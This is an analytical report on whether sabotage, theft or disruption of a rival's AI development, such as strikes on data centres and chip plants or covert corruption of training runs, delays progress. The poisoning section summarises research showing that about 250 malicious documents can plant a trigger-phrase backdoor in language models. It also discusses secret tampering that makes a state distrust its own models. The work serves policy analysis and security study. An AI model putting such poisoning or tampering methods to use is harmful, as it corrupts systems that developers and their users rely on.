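# Whether sabotage or disruption of rival AI development can slow progress

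## What interference means and what AI progress depends on

Some governments and companies fear that a rival will build far more capable AI than they have and use it to gain economic or military power. They could respond by interfering with the rival's work, whether by damaging it, stealing from it or cutting off something it needs. Since 2025, proposals to do this have spread from specialist papers to established security think tanks, and nearly all of them assume that a project under attack reaches advanced AI later than it otherwise would. That assumption may hold for some kinds of attack but not others. Much depends on which ingredient of AI progress the attack affects and on what the attacker means by slowing a rival down.

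### Sabotage, theft and disruption

Sabotage is deliberate damage to a rival's AI project, covert or open, digital or physical. TechRadar's September 2026 article *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* mentions a recent wartime case that comes close to this, in which Iranian missile strikes on data centres of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, knocked American military systems offline. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds human reasoning.) The strikes are evidence that data centres are exposed, but not yet that hitting them slows research, because the reported losses fell on military operations.

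Theft is taking a rival's model weights, methods or model outputs without permission. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with access can copy them as a file. Outputs are worth stealing because a developer can train its own model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. AFPI's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* accuses Chinese developers of doing this to American models and calls for the US government to work out defences with the American companies. AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, is a partisan advocacy group, and its account of the scale needs corroboration. Whatever the scale, the victim of such a theft still has everything it had before.

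Disruption covers any other act that denies a rival an input it needs, such as chips, power or staff. American export controls are an ongoing example. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, they have restricted China's access to advanced chips for years and forced Chinese laboratories to train on less capable hardware. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes a less obvious form, information operations that would feed local resentment of data centres and of the electricity and water projects that serve them. Such a campaign could lead a town to refuse a permit, which would deny the project a site without damaging any equipment.

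### What it means to slow a rival

The delay from an attack is the extra time a project needs to reach a specified capability, compared with no interference. The capability has to be specified because the same attack may delay one milestone by a year and another by a month. A developer's lead over a rival is how much earlier it reaches the same capability. Worldwide progress is separate from both, and its natural measure is the date when anyone first reaches the capability.

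Suppose Country A is on course to reach some capability in month 24 and Country B in month 27. If A sabotages B and delays it by a year, B reaches the capability in month 39 and A's lead grows from three months to fifteen. The capability still first appears in month 24, so the sabotage has not slowed global progress.

Suppose instead that B attacks A, with the same effect of a year. A now arrives in month 36 and B, in month 27, arrives first. A has lost twelve months and the world three. In general, if the attack leaves the follower's own pace alone, an attack on the leader postpones the first arrival by the smaller of two numbers, the delay d and the lead L:

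postponement of the first arrival = min(d, L)

An attacker who wants to slow AI progress worldwide therefore gains little from hitting one country when the race is close. How close it is remains in dispute. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares existing models and puts China about six months behind the United States over the years 2022 to 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* infers a US lead of one to two years from hardware, estimating that the United States has ten times China's computing power. On Wildeford's figure, even the complete loss of the American frontier would delay the first arrival of a given capability by only about half a year, provided China carried on as before.

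That condition may well not hold. Astral Codex Ten also claims that most advances in method spread quickly between the two countries. If so, a follower loses a source of ideas when the leader stops. An attack on a shared supplier would harm both countries.

The parties also want different things from a delay. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a racer slows its adversary to get ahead, whereas mutual deterrence slows both sides. Slowing both sides equally can still change their relative positions. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers a scenario where the United States and China can each destroy the other's computing power, and concludes that using this option would probably hurt China's chance of winning, because China would have a smaller fraction of what remained.

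### The inputs to AI progress

AI developers rely on compute (the computing power for training and running models), algorithms (the methods for doing so), data, researchers, and the trained weights of earlier models. What an enemy can do to these inputs varies greatly from one to another.

| Input | Can an attacker destroy it? | Can a thief copy it? | How does the victim replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
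| Compute | Yes | No, hardware has to change hands | With new chips, or with chips from other uses |
| Algorithms | Hardly, since people remember them and many are public | Yes | Seldom needs to |
| Data | Only by reaching every copy | Yes | By collecting or generating it again |
| Researchers | A project can lose them | Only what they know, and only in part | By hiring and training, slowly |
| Trained weights | Only by reaching every copy | Yes | By training again, at the price of more compute |

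Most discussion of sabotage focuses on compute because it is the only input to AI development that is both indispensable and possible to destroy physically. A country's compute consists of the chips it already has and the chips it will receive, and each is vulnerable to different kinds of attack.

Existing chips are spread across many data centres and owners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that a single AI company holds between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any one time. A company that loses a site can therefore look for replacements in the large stock held by other firms, rather than wait for new chips to be made.

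A small number of plants make virtually all high-end AI chips, as *The Closing Window* (2026) notes, and building another takes three to five years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Losing a data centre is expensive, but its owner can replace the chips while these plants are still running. Losing the plants themselves would disrupt the supply of new chips for years.

An attacker also has to account for rapid growth in compute, because the chips that exist today are a small part of what a project will use. Current trends imply that by 2030 developers will train models with 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and the same report estimates that chip production could support ten times more than that if investment continues.

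Knowledge, by contrast, is hard to destroy. *The Closing Window*, which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Reversing it would be at least as hard for a foreign saboteur, who has less access than a government restraining its own industry. Weights are nearly as hard to erase once their owner has taken precautions. Forethought expects that the United States could move its weights and algorithms out of its data centres before an enemy destroyed the buildings. The country would then lose computing time but keep what it had learned.

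### Effective compute and intelligence recursion

Because better algorithms get more out of the same chips, counting chips understates what a project can do. Effective compute corrects for this. It is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that efficiency grows about 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a project that gains no new hardware for a year can, by the end, do work that would have needed 3.5 times as many chips at the start. An attacker can reduce the project's hardware, but efficiency will keep growing.

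It may grow more slowly, though, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need compute. The same paper builds this into a model of the "time horizon", the length of task, measured in the time a person would need, that an AI system completes with a given reliability (50% in the paper's main forecast). Compute and time horizons have both grown at steady rates, so under the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. On this view, an attack on hardware slows progress both directly and by preventing experiments that would have improved algorithms.

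The model has some empirical support from a comparison of training compute and time horizon within two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The comparison is evidence about how much a bigger training run helps, but it cannot settle whether compute drives the discovery of algorithms. When two quantities both rise steadily, more than one causal explanation can fit. The paper calls the assumption that compute drives algorithmic discovery contestable, and notes that it rules out by construction a future in which software improves explosively on fixed hardware.

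That future matters here because of intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and progress feeds on itself. Compute would then replace human researchers as well as run the experiments, so a project that lost its chips would also lose its research labour. But if software can improve very fast on whatever hardware survives, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the hardware to slow progress much. Much of the disagreement about sabotage comes from how people weigh these opposing effects.

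In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the literature on deterrence and artificial superintelligence (ASI), Delaney explains that a small lead could grow rapidly once one group automates AI research. If that is right, a rival a few months behind might never catch up, and its government would have a motive to interfere before that automation got far.

### Where the question came from

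The idea of attacking a rival's AI programme reached a wide policy audience in March 2025 with *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). The paper defines superintelligence as AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state that had superintelligence alone could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone, so rivals have a reason to prevent either outcome, by force if necessary. The paper considers sabotage relatively easy because frontier AI needs large data centres that are costly, conspicuous and hard to protect.

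Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name modelled on the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, argue that states have both the motive and the means to disable a rival's AI projects. They expect any open bid for AI dominance to provoke such an attack, and states that understand this to hold back. The possible attacks escalate from espionage to find out how far a rival has got, through covert sabotage and open cyberattack, to physical attack on data centres and the infrastructure behind them. *Against racing to AGI* notes that MAIM's proponents treat physical attack as a last resort. They want states to make this escalation ladder clear to each other in advance, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

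Delaney separates two claims that readers of the paper often treat as one: a forecast that states will behave this way, and a recommendation that they strengthen the arrangement because it is the safest path available. Both depend on the claim that sabotage is easy, but a project may be easy to damage and still hard to delay if the victim can replace what it lost. Delaney counts Chinese attacks as "MAIMing" only if they set American AI development back by at least six months.

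The proposal drew attention quickly. TIME's opinion piece *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, prompted by the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, presented the nuclear comparison to general readers and noted that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted roughly four years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made "Threat of Sabotage" one of four scenarios for the coming years. It described thinking about this scenario as nascent and listed open questions, including how effective sabotage methods are and how long a country would need to build a data centre or produce its own chips. By September 2025 the proposal had met enough objections that Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the case for it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

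A year later the argument was causing diplomatic friction. CNAS (2026) advised American policymakers to run an exercise on when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China developed it first. In a CNAS report, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, discussed infiltration, cyberattack and bombing as options. TechRadar's headline described this as a call to bomb Chinese data centres, although the passages it quotes rank bombing last and call it the most dangerous choice. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, responded that talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism.

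These exchanges reflect three different views of how interference affects the pace of a rival's AI development. Interference can stop a project, so that the victim never reaches the capability or gives up trying. It can only delay the project, so that the victim rebuilds and gets there later. Or it can backfire, because the victim responds by spending much more money or giving most of the country's compute to its leading project, and gets there sooner than it would have without the interference.

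## How destroyed computing power turns into delay

An open attack that destroys AI chips, or the plants that make them, is the simplest form of sabotage and the easiest to quantify. Compute has grown at a fairly steady rate, so analysts can estimate how long new deliveries would take to make up a given loss. The estimated delays range from months to a few years. They depend more on how many chips the victim receives after the attack than on how many the attack destroys.

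### Why compute looks easy to attack

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that developers cannot easily put the data centres that train the most capable models underground, out of reach of conventional weapons, because the sites are so large and give off so much heat. The OpenAI-Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, part of the Stargate building programme, is too large to hide. It draws about 295 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

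A developer that lost such a site could not move its work into just any spare building. Racks of AI chips draw 30 to 250 kilowatts each, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, so an older data centre would need rebuilding first. *AI Sovereignty* treats AI growth in general as limited by whichever input runs short, so a country with plenty of chips can still stall for lack of electricity or water. Its model is qualitative, so it helps identify where a shortage would slow progress but doesn't estimate how long the shortage or the delay would last.

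The supply of new chips looks more fragile still. Making a semiconductor can take more than a thousand process steps, and some circuits need as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Losing one input can halt production far downstream even when every other component is available. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes that governments monitor chip production, which it describes as feasible because so few firms can do the critical steps and a country would struggle to copy them in secret. The draft acknowledges that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, which already makes some notable AI chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the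 best AI hardware for months or years.

### The arithmetic of replacement

Suppose a country's stock of AI chips triples every year, and an attacker destroys 90% of it in one day but leaves the chip plants alone. (These figures are illustrative, and so are the delays that follow from them.) Call the stock just before the attack 1. Without the attack, the stock would be 3^t after t years. With it, the country is short of the 0.9 it lost, but new chips keep arriving on schedule:

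stock after t years = 3^t − 0.9

The stock returns to its old level after about seven months. The country had planned to triple its stock by month 12 and does so about three months late. It had planned to reach nine times its stock by month 24 and does so about one month late. The delay shrinks because the number of missing chips stays the same while deliveries keep growing.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. If an attack destroys a fraction f of a stock that grows g-fold a year, the country reaches M times its original stock late by

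delay in years = log(1 + f/M) / log g

Destroying half of the stock would delay reaching the tripled level by 1.7 months, and destroying 90% would delay it by 2.9 months. The attacker would therefore have to destroy nearly twice as much to add only 1.2 months of delay.

If the attacker also destroys 90% of every later delivery, the country always has a tenth of the chips it planned to have. A stock that triples each year takes about 25 months to grow tenfold, so the country reaches every level of compute about 25 months late, no matter how high that level is. Faster growth shortens the delay in both kinds of attack. In this one, the delay would be about 40 months if compute doubled each year and about 20 months if it quadrupled.

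An attacker could also leave existing chips alone and cut only deliveries of new ones. The table compares the three attacks, assuming that computing power triples each year and that losses are 90%.

| What the attacker destroys | Return to the old level | Tripled level, planned for month 12 | Ninefold level, planned for month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chips, once | 7 months after the attack | 3 months late | 1 month late |
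| Deliveries from then on | The stock never falls | 21 months late | 24 months late |
| Both | 25 months after the attack | 25 months late | 25 months late |

When a project still needs several times its present compute, nearly all the delay comes from lost deliveries, because the supply of chips is growing so quickly. If a country's stock of chips triples each year, two-thirds of the chips it will own a year from now have yet to arrive.

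Damaged chip plants eventually return to production, though, and the delay depends heavily on how much they produce when they do. Suppose a country planned to reach 27 times its original stock of computing power by month 36, but an attack cuts chip deliveries by 90% for two years. If the rebuilt plants immediately produce the volume originally planned for the date they reopen, the country reaches that level less than three months late. If they restart at their pre-attack volume and grow from there, it does so nearly two years late. The actual delay would probably fall between these cases, because the industry would have spent two years rebuilding instead of expanding but would have kept its designs and much of its skilled staff.

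### From chips to capability

Counting chips leaves out the research that a project would have done with them. In the example of a single attack on existing chips, the country ends the first year with 70% of the stock it had planned, but it has done only about half of the computing it had planned for that year. If capability depends on all the computing that a project has ever done, including its experiments, the delay is longer but still shrinks with time. The milestone due in month 12 comes about four months late instead of three, and the one due in month 24 comes a little over two months late instead of one.

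Better algorithms could shorten the delay. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year. If that continued whatever happened to the hardware, effective compute would grow about tenfold a year (3 × 3.5), and a lasting loss of 90% of all chips would cause a delay of about 12 months instead of 25. If efficiency rose only as fast as compute did, the project would need as many chips as before to reach a given capability, and the delay would still be 25 months. Astral Codex Ten infers a similar range, one to two years, from America's tenfold advantage in compute. That rough conversion suggests that 25 months is towards the upper end of the delay that a lasting tenfold loss would cause at today's pace.

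Diminishing returns complicate the estimate further. Because researchers run their most promising experiments first, a laboratory with ten times the chips makes less than ten times the progress, and one left with a tenth of its chips keeps more than a tenth of its pace. If research speed rose with the square root of compute (again an illustration), destroying 90% of the chips would leave research at about 32% of its former speed, and destroying 99% would leave it at 10%. To nearly stop research, an attacker would have to find almost every cluster.

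Intelligence recursion makes these numbers much less certain. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of a millionfold increase in effective compute during the first year after AI systems fully automate research inside a company that is going as fast as it can. At a steady pace, that is a tenfold increase every two months, so a project that lost 90% of its hardware would recover in about two months if software research continued at the same speed. But the automated researchers run on those chips, so losing hardware would also slow the research. Two months is therefore close to the minimum delay. The actual delay depends on how fast a much smaller population of AI researchers could work, and nobody has observed an AI project in that condition.

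### A model of strikes on American and Chinese compute

A 2026 quantitative model of strikes combines most of these factors. It forecasts each country's compute instead of assuming steady tripling, and it ties the growth of algorithmic efficiency to the compute available for research. The code and an interactive version are public, so others can change the inputs.

The calculation starts with the effective compute that a developer would need to train a system of a given capability. The capability levels come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and include an AI system better than the best human AI researchers, and superintelligence. The model projects how much compute the United States and China will have, using a forecast of worldwide growth by Romeo Dean and data from the research organisation Epoch AI that help to divide the total between countries and sites. China starts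 with about 14% of the world's compute. The model cuts this to 9% by the date of the attack, on the assumption that the United States will have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and the renting of chips abroad. The projected compute feeds a model of software progress, also from the AI Futures Project, which produces a date for each capability. The calculation is then repeated without the compute that an attack would destroy, and the delay is the difference between the two dates for each capability.

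The scenarios vary in how much the attacker destroys and for how long.

Limited attacks hit either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain. On present trends, a few dozen sites will hold most of each country's compute, and the model includes scenarios in which 50% to 90% of it is lost. Even the 90% loss has little effect on the date of superintelligence because, as the arithmetic above shows, new deliveries soon far exceed the compute lost. An attack on the chip plants alone causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long. The model assumes that such an attack would remove more than 90% of new compute for years.

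A combined attack on existing compute and the supply chain cannot delay progress much longer than an attack on the supply chain alone. But it stays effective closer to the arrival of superintelligence, because a country that has lost its installed chips has to rely on new ones.

A continuing attack damages the chip plants, destroys 90% of existing compute, and then destroys 90% of whatever comes online each month. Few new chips are made, and most of those are lost once installed, so this causes the longest delays, though it would amount to an open-ended war.

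The author suggests treating strikes on compute as causing a delay of very roughly one to five years. In every scenario, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by three years at most. The one-to-five-year range must refer to the larger attacks, since losing only the existing data centres causes a delay well below it. The delays shrink if the victim's government gives the surviving compute to its leading project, which in the model nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack.

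The numbers warrant more caution than most forecasts because the capability targets and the software model come from the same group, and Dean co-authored that group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*. If the group is wrong about how AI research speeds up, the error will affect nearly every part of the result. If automated research yields much less than expected, hardware would matter for longer, which would help the attacker.

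The model also assumes that the destruction happens. Its author expects that a serious attack would involve several dozen sites, which a nuclear-armed country would defend, and considers a successful Chinese attack on American compute almost infeasible. China would also hurt itself by destroying the chip plants that supply the United States, because it still gets many of its best chips from the same source. The delay figures therefore apply only if a very large military attack succeeds. A failed attack would cause less delay and might still start the same war.

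Even so, the main finding does not depend on the details. If compute grows fast and the victim keeps building, a single attack delays advanced AI but does not prevent it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* also expresses doubt that sabotage can deny a rival progress, and lists this among the reasons threats of sabotage may not be credible.

### Whether the victim keeps building

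Both the simple arithmetic and the strike model assume that the victim spends whatever it takes to keep building on schedule. Of their assumptions, this is the most likely to be wrong in a way that helps the attacker. Investors may not want to pay for a second data centre where an enemy has just destroyed the first, and insurers may refuse to cover it. The paper that presents the strike model accepts this, but argues that a government which thought AI important enough to fight over might well pay instead.

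Suppose again that an attacker destroys 90% of existing chips once, but that the attack also frightens investors. The country now builds at a pace that would have doubled its computing power each year, instead of tripling it, had no chips been destroyed. It reaches the ninefold level about 16 months late, compared with one month if building had continued as planned. Slower building alone would account for 14 of those months. Most of the delay would then come from investors' loss of confidence, which is much harder to predict than the loss of chips.

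The wait for power, as well as a lack of money, could hold up rebuilding. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that how quickly a new data centre gets power affects its returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do, because projects wait for permits and then for a grid connection. Even chips that arrive on schedule can't be used until a building with electricity is ready. If an attack left many sites needing new connections at once, the wait would be longer than the delivery figures imply. In an emergency, a government could shorten it by overriding the permit process or taking power from other users.

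The same analysis estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5% of its total value. This gives owners a strong reason to finish quickly, but the sum is modest compared with the risk of losing the whole building, so commercial incentives alone may not bring investors back while the danger lasts.

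How states would react is a matter of judgement. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes the AI race between the United States and China as barely controlled, constrained only by financial and physical limits. If he is right, a government that feared losing the race would have good reason to push against those limits after an attack, and the assumption of continued building would hold. That assumption would fail if the attack were part of a wider war that damaged the economy, or if the public turned against the project that had attracted the attack. Either case would lengthen the delay, and neither is covered by the arithmetic or the strike model.

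### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

The only recent case of an enemy damaging large commercial data centres comes from the Gulf. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities on 1 March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates directly and another came down near a third in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it chose the Bahrain facility because Amazon supported the American military, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*.

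The effects looked small at first. AP described the disruption in early March as localised and limited, and AWS said recovery in the Emirates was progressing. AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three separate "availability zones" so that one can take over from another. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that Amazon could lose a single data centre without much trouble, but that losing several in one zone might leave too little capacity for the work.

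Recovery was far slower than the early statements suggested. On 15 September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore the resources and data that customers had kept only in one of its three Emirati zones. It was still working to restore the other two zones. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region, where several zones were damaged, was effectively offline. AWS did not expect to have more news for its Bahraini customers until early 2027. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, described the loss of customer data in both countries as permanent.

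A few drones can put a data centre out of action for more than half a year, which supports the view that these buildings are fragile. The outage is much weaker evidence about the pace of a project that owns many data centres, because repair time determines the length of a delay only if the owner cannot move the work elsewhere. AWS told customers to move their work to other regions, of which it had 39 worldwide. It also had little reason to hurry repairs in a place where it expected the conflict to keep operations unpredictable.

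Customers who had stored their data only in the damaged zone lost it, while a copy in another region would have survived. The same would be true of a developer's trained weights.

The strikes in the Gulf don't show how long a frontier AI project would stall after a similar attack, and the stall could be shorter or longer than the Gulf outage. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) describes the damaged sites as cloud-computing facilities. Cloud services consist of many separate tasks, which a provider can spread across its remaining machines. A large training run needs thousands of chips working closely together, and only a few sites in the world could take over the largest runs. Losing one of those sites could stop a run until the developer found enough suitable chips elsewhere, a problem that Amazon's customers did not face.

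They do offer some early evidence on whether building continues under threat. Amazon has committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026, according to Haranas, and says it remains committed to its customers in Bahrain and the Emirates. The Emirates, however, may redesign their flagship AI project, a planned five-gigawatt Stargate campus covering ten square miles. BolNews, citing Reuters, reports that the country is considering spreading the campus over several locations, putting some of it underground and protecting it with blast-resistant concrete and missile interceptors. Amazon lost a tiny part of a worldwide business, whereas the Emirates would be putting a large share of their AI capacity within range of the same drones. A country whose main AI sites had been attacked would be in a position closer to that of the Emirates.

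## Covert interference with training runs and laboratories

A state that wants to slow a rival without starting a war could secretly corrupt a training run or make a laboratory less productive. This can delay the rival without destroying any chips, because engineers have to notice the fault, find its cause and redo whatever it spoiled. One damaged run probably delays the rival by days or weeks, while a slight loss of productivity that nobody notices could delay it longer.

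### How hidden damage costs time

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so that they can return to an earlier state when something goes wrong. The delay from a hidden fault therefore depends on how old the last trustworthy copy is as well as on how quickly engineers find the problem:

delay to the run = training between the last trusted copy and the damage + time until someone notices + time to diagnose the fault

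Suppose a fault corrupts a run, nobody notices for 14 days, and engineers need 3 more days to find the cause. If the last trusted saved copy dates from just before the damage, the developer loses 17 days, counting the discarded training and the wait for a diagnosis. With a copy a week older, the loss would be 24 days. If the engineers can't tell when the damage began, they may have to use an even older copy or, in the worst case, restart the run.

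The project as a whole may be delayed less than the run, because other teams continue their research and the idle chips can do other work during the diagnosis. The project loses the full 17 days only if its next milestone has to wait for that run.

Now suppose that interference makes a whole laboratory 10% less productive for a year, and nobody notices. The laboratory would do about 328 days' worth of research in that year, leaving it about 37 days behind. That is more than twice the 17-day delay from the corrupted run, which the slowdown would match after 170 days.

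A loss like this would be hard to spot because many experiments fail for ordinary reasons and nobody knows how productive the year would otherwise have been. But the interference would have to affect most of the laboratory's work and continue for months, which gives the staff many chances to find it. A 37-day loss would therefore require a saboteur with unusual access and luck.

### Whether developers notice and roll back

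MIRI argues that interfering with model development achieves little. Developers track a model's performance closely during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of data. They would probably notice the damage long before the run ended, and could then restart from the last good copy. MIRI also expects little from malware that damages hardware, as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, because the victim could contain it before it reached most of the chips, if necessary by turning off the power.

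MIRI also draws on two war games, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides but did not halt either. MIRI admits that the sample is limited, and a war game's outcome partly reflects what its designers and players already believe about sabotage.

Records of accidental faults are better evidence, because large training runs break down several times a day without sabotage. The best-known record is from 2024, when Meta trained Llama 3 405B, an open model, on up to 16,384 GPUs (the chips on which most developers train their models). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training because automated systems restarted it. The interruptions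 therefore took up less than five and a half days in total, or under 19 minutes each on average.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer and larger job that lost even less time. This recurring Meta job ran on about 32,000 GPUs and spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training.

| Training | GPUs | Recorded faults | Share of time spent on useful training | Source |
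|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 405B, 54 days | 16,384 | 419 interruptions | Over 90% | *The Ghost in the Datacenter* |
| ByteDance, three months | 9,600 | 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures | 97% | *The Ghost in the Datacenter* |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 | 678 interruptions | 95–97% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Meta, estimate for a larger cluster | 100,000 | One failure every 18 minutes | 44% with older recovery methods, 80% with newer ones | Salpekar and colleagues |

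ByteDance counted failures and Meta counted interruptions to a job, so their fault counts are not comparable. The share of time spent on useful training matters more for sabotage than the number of faults. At 100,000 GPUs, a run that stops completely after each failure takes up to ten minutes to recover and then trains for only eight minutes before the next one. Meta's newer method lets most of the cluster continue while one part restarts. Developers need such methods even if no one attacks them, and the methods also limit what a saboteur could gain by interrupting a run.

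Most of these faults are obvious, though. The closest accidental equivalent to covert damage is silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without an error message. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta blamed it for six of the interruptions to Llama 3, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. In the newer Meta job, engineers attributed 37 interruptions to numerical errors or silent corruption and traced them to seven machines. Each investigation took several hours to several days, so the three days of diagnosis in the example above are realistic.

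Meta's engineers traced one of these errors to 32 of the two trillion numbers in a model, which supports MIRI's view that close monitoring can reveal very small damage. Automated diagnosis has a better record with faults that stop the work. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, all of which froze the job, and their tool identified the responsible machine in 97.8% of cases.

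Some faults slow a run without stopping it. *MCCL* (2026) cites evidence that slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average, and that those caused by hardware faults can last much longer. Even so, hours of slow training are far less than the year of lost productivity in the example.

These records are biased in favour of MIRI's argument because they contain only the faults that somebody found. A saboteur would also try to hide the damage, which could make it harder to find than an accidental fault. Frequent breakdowns could even delay recognition of an attack, since engineers who see several failures a day have little reason to suspect sabotage. The records therefore show that developers recover quickly once they know of a fault, but are much weaker evidence of how long deliberate damage might go unnoticed.

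### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had disrupted the company's AI training, affecting 8,000 GPUs and causing up to $10 million in damage. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*, reports that ByteDance confirmed the dismissal and accused the intern of malicious interference, but called the figures "seriously exaggerated". ByteDance said the intern's actions had not affected its large models or commercial projects. No link between the intern and a rival has been reported.

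ByteDance then sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, which Insurance Journal (2024) described as an unusually large claim against an intern. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleged that the intern had tampered with one research project in June and July 2024 because they were unhappy with how it allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed the intern that August. The intern repeatedly denied involvement. Legal experts thought the claim matched the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power.

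The 2024 coverage doesn't include a ruling. That December, the intern reportedly won a Best Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as lead author of a paper written with ByteDance colleagues, according to TechNode's *Sued ex-intern from ByteDance reportedly wins an award* (2024).

If ByteDance's allegations are true, one insider interfered with a project for up to two months, much longer than the 14 days in the example. The company had a commercial reason to play down the damage, but even the figures in online rumours were for money and chips, not time. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the project was delayed. By ByteDance's account, the damage stayed within a single research team, so its main models were not delayed.

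### Tampering that makes a state distrust its own models

MIRI's argument depends on damage that shows up in a model's performance, but some tampering is hidden in normal use. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few corrupted documents in the training data could give a model a hidden behaviour. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main experiment, a successfully poisoned model produced gibberish when a particular phrase appeared and otherwise behaved normally.

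Souly and colleagues found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of every size they tested, while 100 were not. For the largest models in the study, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison, but here success depended on the number of documents. It is unknown whether this holds for frontier models such as Meta's two-trillion-parameter model, which is about 150 times the size of the largest one tested.

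The study has no direct bearing on the speed of AI development. A poisoned model takes as long to train as a clean one and is just as capable in ordinary use, so the poisoning would not delay a developer that never discovered it. The study assumes that the attacker wants to preserve the model's capabilities so that nobody notices the tampering.

Tampering could delay a developer that suspects it. Delaney makes this point in reply to the view that sabotage would fail to constrain American AI development. If China secretly tampered with American training runs, or merely claimed to have, the United States might not trust its own models for sensitive uses such as military ones. That hesitation would make it harder to turn a lead in AI into military dominance.

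Rolling back to a saved copy is a poor remedy here, because the performance records look normal and the developer can't tell from them which copy is clean. The developer could inspect the model, restrict its use or retrain it on data it trusts more. In separate experiments, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a hidden behaviour, but at rates that varied in ways they could not explain, so it is hard to know how much extra training would be enough.

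An unsupported claim of tampering is easy to make but also easy to dismiss. To be believed, a state would have to offer its rival some proof, which might help the rival find and remove the tampering. Distrust probably lasts longest when the victim has real evidence of a breach but cannot tell how far it went.

As long as humans do most of the research, distrust of AI systems would delay their use more than their development. Under intelligence recursion, where AI systems do the research, development would depend on using them. A developer that doubted its AI researchers would have to check their work or stop using them, and either would slow progress towards the next model.

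### The pauses of 2026

Several AI developers paused their own training in 2026, in some cases because they found that their models and computer systems were less secure than they had believed. Although sabotage did not cause these pauses, they are a useful comparison because their lengths are public.

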